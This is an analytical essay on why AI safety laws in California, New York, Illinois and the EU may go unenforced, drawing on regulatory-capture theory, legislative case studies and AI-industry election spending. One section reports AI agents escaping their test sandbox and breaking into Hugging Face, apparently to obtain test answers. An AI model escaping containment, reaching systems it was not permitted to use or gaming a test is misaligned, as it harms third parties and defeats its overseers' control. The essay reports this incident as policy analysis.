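# Political incentives and the enforcement of AI safety regulation

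## The steps from a safety rule to its enforcement

AI safety regulation consists of laws that require AI developers to guard against serious harm from their systems. Developers must typically assess a model's dangers, publish their precautions, report accidents to the government and, in a few places, let in outside auditors. Most of these laws date from the last three years, and how they work in practice depends largely on people who did not write them.

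Once a duty to report accidents within 15 days takes effect, it binds every company it covers. But a company that doesn't report faces no penalty until an official finds out, opens a case and either wins it or obtains a settlement. Some companies will comply anyway, out of caution or conviction, or because they already do what the rule requires. Whether the rest comply depends largely on how likely they think enforcement is.

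Seven steps lead from a proposed safety rule to its enforcement. A bill passes; its text defines duties and penalties; the law survives until it takes effect; an authority gets staff and money; the authority learns of a breach; it decides to act; and a court rules against the company, or the company concedes before a ruling. The person who decides at each step usually has an election to win, a budget to defend or a career to consider, as well as opinions about AI.

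### The laws

Four laws supply most of the examples. Three are American state laws aimed at "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general AI models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only the state attorney general can sue over a breach, for at most $1 million per violation.

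New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the final version of March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The main institutional difference is that New York gives an existing state regulator, the Department of Financial Services, the power to write detailed rules and enforce them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

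Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the audits start a year later, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

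The European Union's AI Act is much broader, but one part of it places safety duties on providers of "general-purpose" models (those usable for many tasks) with "systemic risk". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

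The United States has no comprehensive federal AI safety statute. On 2 December 2026, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without one. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the most advanced House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was then being rewritten, and one of its two sponsors had not accepted the rewrite.

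### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Much of the argument about these laws now concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests so that it could measure their full ability. The AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

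Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including one it had never released. OpenAI says its security team spotted anomalous activity internally, but acknowledges that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time the two teams spoke. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests days after Hugging Face stopped it.

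OpenAI's technical report of 26 August was more critical of the company, showing that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of its models breaking out of test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had requested that analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so it is not an independent check on the earlier warning signs.

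The Hugging Face hack fell outside the reporting duty in SB 53, and California's attorney general alleged a public nuisance and unfair competition when he sued OpenAI over it in November, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that every major AI lab has identified the problem. In July, however, KQED counted only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly reported containment failures. It cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not prove they had had none.

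### Who decides, and what they want

The motives named here are a starting assumption, based on what ordinarily motivates people in such posts. The record seldom shows which motive was behind a particular official's decision.

**Passing the bill.** Legislators want re-election, so they attend to party leaders, donors and voters who care about the subject. Many also want the policy for its own sake. Governors consider the state's employers and often their own prospects for another office. A bill needs the consent of many of these people. LegiScan's record of the California bill, *CA SB53* (2025), lists eight committee votes, three floor votes and seven rounds of amendment in under nine months, followed by the governor's signature. Nobody voted against the bill until the end of August.

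However, early agreement does not guarantee that a bill will pass. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with the same computing threshold as California's cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House sent the majority leader a letter calling it "unfixable". There is no record of how many senators would have voted for the bill without the letter.

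**Writing the text.** Lawmakers settle the wording while they are still collecting votes, so stronger wording can lose them support. Company lobbyists want narrow definitions and small penalties. The sponsor wants an effective law but also needs the bill to pass. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had already lost an earlier AI safety bill to a veto by Governor Gavin Newsom. He told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill that would be "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". Securing a governor's signature can weaken a bill considerably, because a few words in a definition determine whether an event counts as a breach.

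**Surviving until the law takes effect.** Legislatures usually leave time between a law's signing and its effective date so that companies can prepare. Opponents can use that time to ask the legislature for a delay, ask a court to strike the law down or ask Congress to override it. By then, the lawmakers needed to defend the law may have moved on to other causes or lost their seats. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a lighter one, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The audit duty in Illinois is open to similar challenges for almost eighteen months before it takes effect.

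**Getting staff and money.** Budget committees and governors decide how much funding enforcement gets, usually in a different year from the vote on the law and while weighing it against schools and hospitals. Agency heads want larger budgets, but they also have older duties with more vocal constituencies. One section of SB 53, which creates a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, becomes operative only if the legislature appropriates funds for it. The law's safety duties don't depend on an appropriation, but the Office of Emergency Services still needs someone to read the incident reports, and the attorney general's office needs someone who can tell a bad safety framework from a good one. New York needs even more because it has to staff and fund a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes.

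**Learning of a breach.** The company first decides whether to report a breach. Its managers know what happened and have commercial reasons to read a reporting duty narrowly, though a scandal over concealment may hurt them more than a candid report. Employees can also go to the authorities, and SB 53 protects certain safety staff who do, but speaking up still puts their friendships and careers at risk. Illinois adds two more routes. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the attorney general as well as the state's emergency agency, according to a summary by Illinois Senate GOP (2026), and from 2028 an auditor will review compliance every year.

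In the Hugging Face case, the public first learned of the intrusion from the victim. That was partly luck, because Hugging Face had the skill to detect it and chose to publish. A less capable victim might have noticed nothing, and an escape that harmed no outsider would have left no victim to report it. KQED asked how often models in development have escaped at companies that decided not to disclose it, a question nobody in government could answer.

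**Deciding to act.** An authority that knows of a breach may still decide not to act. In California and Illinois, the decision belongs to an elected attorney general, who may want publicity, another term or higher office, but who also has to avoid an expensive defeat in court. An appointed regulator depends more on whoever appointed them, wants to protect the agency's budget and reputation, and may later seek work in the industry. European Commission officials need the support of national governments that are trying to attract AI investment.

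A dispute over American export controls, a different body of law, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell why such decisions are made. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, on suspicion of smuggling restricted chips. According to a *New York Times* report summarised by Lau and colleagues, the investigation continued until lawyers for the chipmaker Nvidia, Megaspeed's supplier, contacted the agents. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce maintains that it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist about a year later, in November 2026, and House Democrats are now investigating why it took so long. Pressure, caution or an ordinary referral between departments could each have produced much the same sequence of events.

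**Making the company yield.** Judges decide whether the authority has proved its case, and they care about the statute, precedent and the risk of reversal on appeal. Company managers decide whether to fight until a judge rules. They compare the burden of complying with the penalty for losing, and a fine can be small by comparison. For a company at the revenue threshold for SB 53's heaviest duties, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. A court order to change how the company tests its models would matter much more to managers, and so might the loss of a large market.

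### Why the steps multiply

Suppose that a law has passed and that each of the six remaining steps has an 80% chance of going well. The chance that all six do is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^6 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. Every step looked likely, and the whole is nevertheless a one-in-four affair. For even odds overall, each step would need a chance of about 89%. Making one of the six certain while the others stay at 80% raises the total only to 33%. A single bad step does far more damage: if the authority has a 10% chance of ever learning of a breach, no improvement elsewhere can lift the total above 10%.

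The 80% is illustrative and not based on data. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposes many of these bills, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%. Using that rate for passage and 80% for each of the other six steps would lower the total to 3%. But the count includes AI bills on every subject, so it is a poor guide to the prospects of a serious safety bill with a determined sponsor.

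The steps are also not independent. Multiplying the 80% chances is correct if each is the chance of clearing a step given that the law has cleared all the earlier ones. If each is the chance of clearing a step considered alone, the total depends on how the steps are correlated. A governor who cares about AI safety will probably sign the bill, fund the office and appoint a willing regulator, and if the law always cleared either all six steps or none, the total would be 80%. Success at one step can also make success at another less likely, which can bring the total below 26%. For example, strict duties and large fines give companies more reason to sue, lobby for delay and wait for the next election, while a mild law may survive because there is little in it to enforce.

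Taking the product also means treating each failure as final, which it often is not. Wiener's second bill became law a year after the veto of his first. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, has since unseated a state senator, and he told a Washington panel in December that he would bring the proposal back, as Keith reports.

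## Why legislators back or block safety bills

Most AI bills fail at the first of the seven steps. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) found that only about 12% of the state bills introduced in 2025 became law. Some of the rest probably never had a chance, since a legislator can get press coverage for introducing a bill even if it fails. Between the 1960s and 1980, economists and political scientists also developed an explanation for why bills with broad benefits tend to struggle. They were thinking mostly of industries like trucking, and their explanation only partly fits AI.

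### Why small groups organise and large ones don't

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. A law that makes everyone safer also benefits people who didn't campaign for it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. Free-riding gets worse as a group grows, because each contribution matters less and nobody notices a missing one. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to make paying for the whole effort alone worthwhile.

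Suppose that a safety rule is worth $10 to each of a state's 40 million residents and costs five AI companies $40 million each. The benefit is

40 million × $10 = $400 million,

and the cost is

5 × $40 million = $200 million.

The rule's benefit is twice its cost, yet no resident has reason to spend more than $10 on getting it passed. The sensible amount is far lower, because one person's letter barely changes the odds. If a letter raised the rule's chances of passing by one in a million, it would be worth a thousandth of a cent to its writer.

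The calculation is different for companies. If $1 million of lobbying lowers the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points, the company that pays for it saves 0.05 × $40 million = $2 million on average. The lobbying is worth it even if the other four companies free-ride, each saving $2 million without contributing. To match that $1 million, an advocacy group would need $10 from each of 100,000 residents, all of whom would benefit from the rule even if they gave nothing.

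These numbers are invented, and the $10 would be especially hard to estimate for AI. It might represent a one-in-ten-thousand reduction in the chance of losing $100,000, a benefit nobody would notice receiving.

Large groups do sometimes organise, but Olson thought they usually need something besides the common cause to hold their members, such as compulsory dues in a trade union or cheap insurance from a professional association. AI safety groups instead get around this problem by raising much of their money from foundations and a few wealthy donors. That makes them a small organised group too, even if the people they hope to protect are not.

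### What politicians do about it

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler treated regulation as something politicians supply to organised groups in exchange for votes and money. He concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Some of his evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which were generally looser where farmers owned many trucks and tighter where trucks competed closely with the railways. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion in arguing against writing new laws for each new technology.

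This process doesn't require corruption. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the process often works through the companies' greater expertise, officials who move between government and industry, and influence over which subjects get attention.

If Stigler was right, it's puzzling that industries don't get everything they want. Sam Peltzman, his colleague at Chicago, took up that problem in 1976. His answer was that consumers have votes too, and a politician who gives one side everything loses support that would have been cheap to keep. Peltzman's model concerns prices, but the reasoning carries over to safety. Let s be the strictness of a rule, V(s) the support it wins among the public and L(s) the support it loses among companies. The politician's best choice is the strictness at which

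V′(s) = L′(s),

meaning that a slightly stricter rule would lose as much support as it gained. On this account the usual result is a compromise, and the compromise gets stricter if the public starts to pay attention.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, thought that no single story covered all regulation. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits:

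| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as in labour law | Client politics: an industry wins favours that hardly anyone else notices, such as a subsidy |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody mobilises the public against an industry, as with car safety | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most people benefit, as with Social Security |

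A frontier AI safety law belongs in the bottom-left box, where a few companies bear the costs and the benefits are spread across the public. Congress passed many laws of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s, although Olson's argument suggests that they should almost never pass. Wilson argued that a "policy entrepreneur" can act on behalf of people who haven't organised, usually with help from a scandal and the press. The standard example is Ralph Nader, who published a book on dangerous cars in 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, the Senate found out, and Congress passed a car-safety law before the end of 1966.

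In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that the company and its competitors were building systems they wouldn't be able to control. Within days, dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack the same week. The resignation produced a burst of activity that two months of news about the hack had not. It did not produce a federal law, and the same article reported little sign that one was coming.

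Wilson's categories also depend on how people perceive a law's costs and benefits, so lobbyists can try to change which category a law seems to fit. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Legislators who believe the estimate would see state AI laws as costing the whole country money, roughly $1,800 per person, rather than costing a few companies money for everyone else's benefit.

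### AI companies disagree with one another

AI companies do not act as a bloc, although the worked example treats the five companies as one. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, the first of Scott Wiener's two AI safety bills. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that California should probably pass it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed the second bill, SB 53, while OpenAI raised concerns about it.

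Positions also shift over time. By September 2026, OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks on AI in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). But Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law as a state legislator, accused OpenAI's lobbyists of claiming to have supported bills they had lobbied against, as Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports. Bores is not a neutral witness, since a super PAC with an OpenAI co-founder among its largest donors had just spent millions to defeat him.

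A company might ask for regulation for several reasons. Its managers may believe that the technology is dangerous. The company may already do what the law would require, in which case the law costs it little and mostly affects competitors. It may prefer one federal law to many state laws, or expect a law to pass anyway and want to influence the drafting. Any of these motives could lead to the same public statement. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that many AI leaders had said by the autumn that governments could play a crucial role in supervising development, but that it was unclear how much oversight their companies would accept.

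Critics of AI regulation usually emphasise the advantage it can give some companies over their competitors. Dickinson argues that rules written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies that dominate it, because those companies are best placed to shape the rules. The arithmetic partly supports this. If compliance costs every covered company $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. The larger company might well gain more from its advantage over competitors than it spends on compliance.

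But SB 53's revenue threshold spares start-ups most of the burden until they are quite large. And if frontier safety laws mainly protected the biggest companies, those companies should have asked for SB 1047, but three of them fought it. Dickinson's argument probably works better against laws that apply to companies of every size.

Legislators find it easier to vote for a safety bill when AI companies disagree about it. If every company warns that a bill would drive the industry out of the state, legislators have to take the risk seriously because they have few ways to check the claim. The warning becomes much less convincing once one leading developer says it can accept the bill.

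### SB 1047 and SB 53

California is the best place to test these ideas, because the same sponsor sent two AI safety bills to the same governor. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, which would be at least $10 million for most covered models. SB 53 doesn't require audits or ban the release of dangerous models, and it caps penalties at $1 million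 per violation.

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Its opponents included the big developers, venture capital firms, academics and some members of Wiener's own party. Eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi criticised it separately. Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission Jan 26* (2026) later cited Lofgren's donations from the tech industry and her financial interests as reasons to distrust her on AI. Her district also includes part of Silicon Valley, so she would have had reason to listen to the industry even without donations.

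California's SB 1047 passed both chambers comfortably, but the votes may be weaker evidence of legislators' commitment to AI safety than they seem. Legislators knew that Governor Newsom might veto the bill, and the legislature has not overridden a veto since 1979. Voting for it let them support AI safety while Newsom took the blame from whichever side his decision angered.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest models and so might give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the tech industry's objections, but his message doesn't confirm that motive.

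The second bill, SB 53, gives reason to doubt Newsom's explanation. It uses the same computing threshold and also pays little attention to where a model is used. Its requirement that a state department review the definitions every year addresses his complaint only slightly. If the size threshold had been the decisive problem in 2024, he should have had serious trouble with SB 53 as well. The bills differed most in their duties and penalties, which were the differences companies cared about.

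Newsom had economic and political reasons to veto SB 1047. California depends heavily on income tax from well-paid tech workers and their shares, and his veto message mentioned that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He couldn't run for governor again, but he was already a likely presidential candidate and would need donors and a good economic record. The veto probably lost him little support among voters, since few would have been following the bill. A second veto in 2025 would have been harder to explain, because the expert group he set up after the first one had recommended more transparency from developers, and SB 53 did roughly that. Signing it let him say that California was regulating AI without holding the industry back, and he described it in roughly those terms.

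This fits Peltzman's theory quite well. Signing the first bill would have done the governor more political harm than he was prepared to accept, whereas he gained from signing the second. The comparison can't prove the theory, because too much else changed in the year between the bills. Anthropic's support was firmer, Congress had still done nothing, and Donald Trump's return to the White House had made state regulation more attractive to a Democratic governor. Any of these might have been enough to get a somewhat stronger bill signed. Wiener seems to think the outcome depends on the governor. In February 2026 he predicted that audits could return under Newsom's successor.

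Ro Khanna was one of the eight Democrats who had asked for the veto, but in September 2026 he called for a new federal AI regulator and for "kill switches" to shut down systems that behave dangerously, a requirement similar to the shutdown duty in SB 1047. He represented a Silicon Valley district both times. He could reasonably say that he had always preferred federal rules to state ones, but a change in the politics of the issue is at least as likely to explain the difference.

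### Connecticut's SB 5

In Connecticut, AI bills passed the state Senate in 2024 and again in 2025 but died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont made clear that he didn't want them. He worried about a small state getting ahead of everyone else on regulation. In 2026 the legislature passed SB 5, a broad AI law, and he signed it.

The CCIA opposed SB 5 at a committee hearing in March, and on 7 May it asked Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". This argument is about the total cost of many state laws, and it gets weaker with each state that passes one. California and New York already had frontier laws by May 2026, so a Connecticut veto would not have given companies a single national standard.

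Lamont was running for a third term that year. A veto would have pleased an industry with few major employers in Connecticut, but it would have meant rejecting the work of his own party's legislators months before an election. Newsom had far more AI jobs and tax revenue to protect. This contrast suggests that frontier developers may be easier to regulate in states where they aren't based, at least until they threaten to withhold a product. The comparison is only suggestive, because SB 5 was broad and many other kinds of company had a stake in it.

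### What happens to the demanding parts

It is easier to count bills than to count what they contain. Carvão and colleagues built an instrument that scores AI proposals by how much weight they give to goals such as safety or national security. It is meant for comparing proposals with each other and doesn't track provisions from draft to law, but researchers could use it to score successive drafts of a bill and see which goals lose weight.

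American states have passed three frontier AI laws so far. All three require safety frameworks and incident reports, but only Illinois added an outside audit, and none kept SB 1047's general ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Publishing a safety framework takes little extra work for a company that has already written one, whereas an audit or a ban could delay a product. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because there are only three laws and they partly copy one another.

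The evidence on lobbying in general is better. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 randomly selected issues in Washington for up to four years. They found little relation between each side's resources and who won. Defending the status quo helped most, because in the majority of cases nothing changed. This counts against a simple version of Stigler, in which money buys policy, but it still puts safety bills at a disadvantage, since their sponsors are nearly always the ones asking for change.

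### Committee chairs and their territory

Legislators also compete with each other, and a safety bill can stall for reasons that have little to do with AI companies. In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft federal AI bill that would have overridden some state laws for three years. The House Democrats' own AI commission rejected it the same day, as Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports. So did the AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety. They objected to losing the state laws, so some of the opposition to a federal safety bill came from people who wanted more safety regulation.

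The commission was working on its own framework for the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Republican majority leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for AI legislation.

Committee chairs have reason to defend their position. *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (The Rio Times, 2026) explains that they control the agenda and the hearings and decide which bills reach a vote. AI concerns many committees, from national security to energy and financial markets, so Senator Ben Ray Luján asked in September for a "select committee", a special panel devoted to AI. He took care to promise that it would "complement, not displace" the existing committees (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026).

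In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues summarise without naming the leaders.

In the Senate, the dispute was public. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for majority leader to support a select committee and withheld his endorsement from both. Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers. Chuck Schumer's office said he was already working with the incoming chairs, and he won the leadership vote on 1 December without taking a position on the committee. Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, both in line to chair committees, didn't commit themselves. Ted Cruz,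 the outgoing chair of Senate Commerce, said that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense".

Hickenlooper was unusually open about the electoral motive. He told the two candidates that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election to show they could deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety.

Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair House Energy and Commerce, wants safeguards on AI and has threatened a nationwide moratorium on data centres (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). In 2007 the committee's chair, John Dingell, fought Speaker Nancy Pelosi's plan for a select committee on climate change. Pelosi created the panel anyway, but without the power to write legislation. When Democrats discussed reviving it in 2018, Pallone argued that the standing committees could do the job. An AI panel might result in a similar compromise,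 with the power to hold hearings while the standing committees keep control of legislation.

Committee chairs can make a decent case against a new AI panel. They already have experienced staff, whereas a new panel would take months to hire any, and Congress's earlier special AI groups got no further than basic proposals and road maps. But chairs who want to regulate AI and those who want to protect the industry have the same reason to oppose a rival committee, so a chair's opposition to the panel is a poor guide to how they would vote on a safety bill.

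Advocacy groups have noticed how much depends on committee chairs. Two days after the election, more than 50 of them asked Schumer and Jeffries to keep allies of the big tech companies out of the relevant posts (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). Lobbying two party leaders is far cheaper than mobilising millions of voters, and it gives the public's side a chance to use the advantage that Olson said companies have because there are few of them.

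Whoever ends up with the bills will still need Republican votes, because Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry and can veto whatever Congress passes. With 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, the Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every member voted.

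## What AI election spending achieved

AI companies, their executives and their investors spent more than a year trying to influence the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. They worked mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two rival networks, both with funding from the AI industry, did most of the spending.

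### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million, Fortune (2025) reported. It supports a single, light federal framework that would override state AI laws. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million. All three could gain financially from lighter rules, because Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars in AI start-ups and Brockman helps run a company subject to the state laws. OpenAI says Brockman donated in a personal capacity, according to Outlook India's *US Midterms 2026*.

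Public First, which supports stricter oversight, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It is run by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. By September its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit couldn't spend Anthropic's gifts on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). But the gifts can pay for the nonprofit's other work, which leaves more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

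Anthropic could profit too, if stricter laws burden its competitors more. Citation Needed's *Networks* mentions critics who suspect the company of promoting policies that suit its business. In a report on WYSU (2026), Molly White, the researcher who runs that tracker, told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, which could be true even if it also had a commercial motive.

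Meta concentrated on state elections. It announced $20 million for a California committee and $45 million for another called the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. But in June, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, listed both as dormant. It found only $1.9 million in spending by Meta, through smaller committees in Texas and Illinois.

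Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach to election spending, and shares a strategist with it. In 2024 the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races. They spent $40 million helping to unseat Sherrod Brown, the crypto sceptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and $10 million attacking Katie Porter in a California Senate primary that she lost. The next Congress passed a law the industry wanted on digital tokens tied to the dollar. The approach worked less well in 2026, when crypto groups spent more than $60 million trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate and he won anyway, according to CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*.

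### Counting the money

Published totals for the AI networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because they cover different things. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings up to 3 November. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, for a total of more than $117 million. The $63 million figure comes from Public First itself.

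Much of the $38 million difference is probably spending that White didn't count. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which is not a federal election. Both networks also have nonprofit arms that can run ads about issues instead of candidates. Leading the Future seems to have spent closer to $37 million directly on candidates. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, gives $27.4 million for the primaries, and Stan gives about $10 million for the general election. That would leave about $42 million of White's total for Public First and the smaller groups.

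Leading the Future's fundraising claims deserve more suspicion. It announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By July its three super PACs had disclosed $75.8 million. Later figures are closer to that amount, with $54 million spent and just over $20 million left after the election, or about $74 million in total. The rest of the $140 million may have been pledges, or money for the nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors.

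Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* counts $3.69 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races. Even $79 million was only about 2% of that total.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal framework | Stricter oversight |
| Largest known funders | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman | Anthropic |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
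| Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

### Electing allies

The most obvious use of election money is to get sympathetic people into office, but campaigns change few minds in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate. They found effects in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. Few of the experiments tested television advertising, which super PACs usually use, so the result is less certain for their campaigns.

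The AI networks spent as if they believed this. Sledge found that they put $50.7 million into primaries and that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Another explanation, from observers he interviewed, was that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

More AI election money went to Alex Bores's race than to any other. Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, ran in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat and lost. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total for both networks, taken from the filings, is lower, at $21.3 million. Fortune (2026) puts the support for Bores at $19 million because it includes every pro-safety super PAC. Whichever count is right, Bores had more AI money behind him than against him.

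Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost the race, but the group didn't gain an ally in the winner, Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. It isn't clear that the group's attacks decided the race. They concentrated on Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for US immigration enforcement, and Bores replied that he had left because of that work.

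Public First's side also sometimes avoided the subject of AI. Off the Kuff's *The AI candidates for Congress* quotes a report on a Texas commercial in which a super PAC connected to Anthropic promoted a Republican as "Trump endorsed" and "strong on border security". When a network's ads are about immigration, a victory is very weak evidence that voters share its views on AI.

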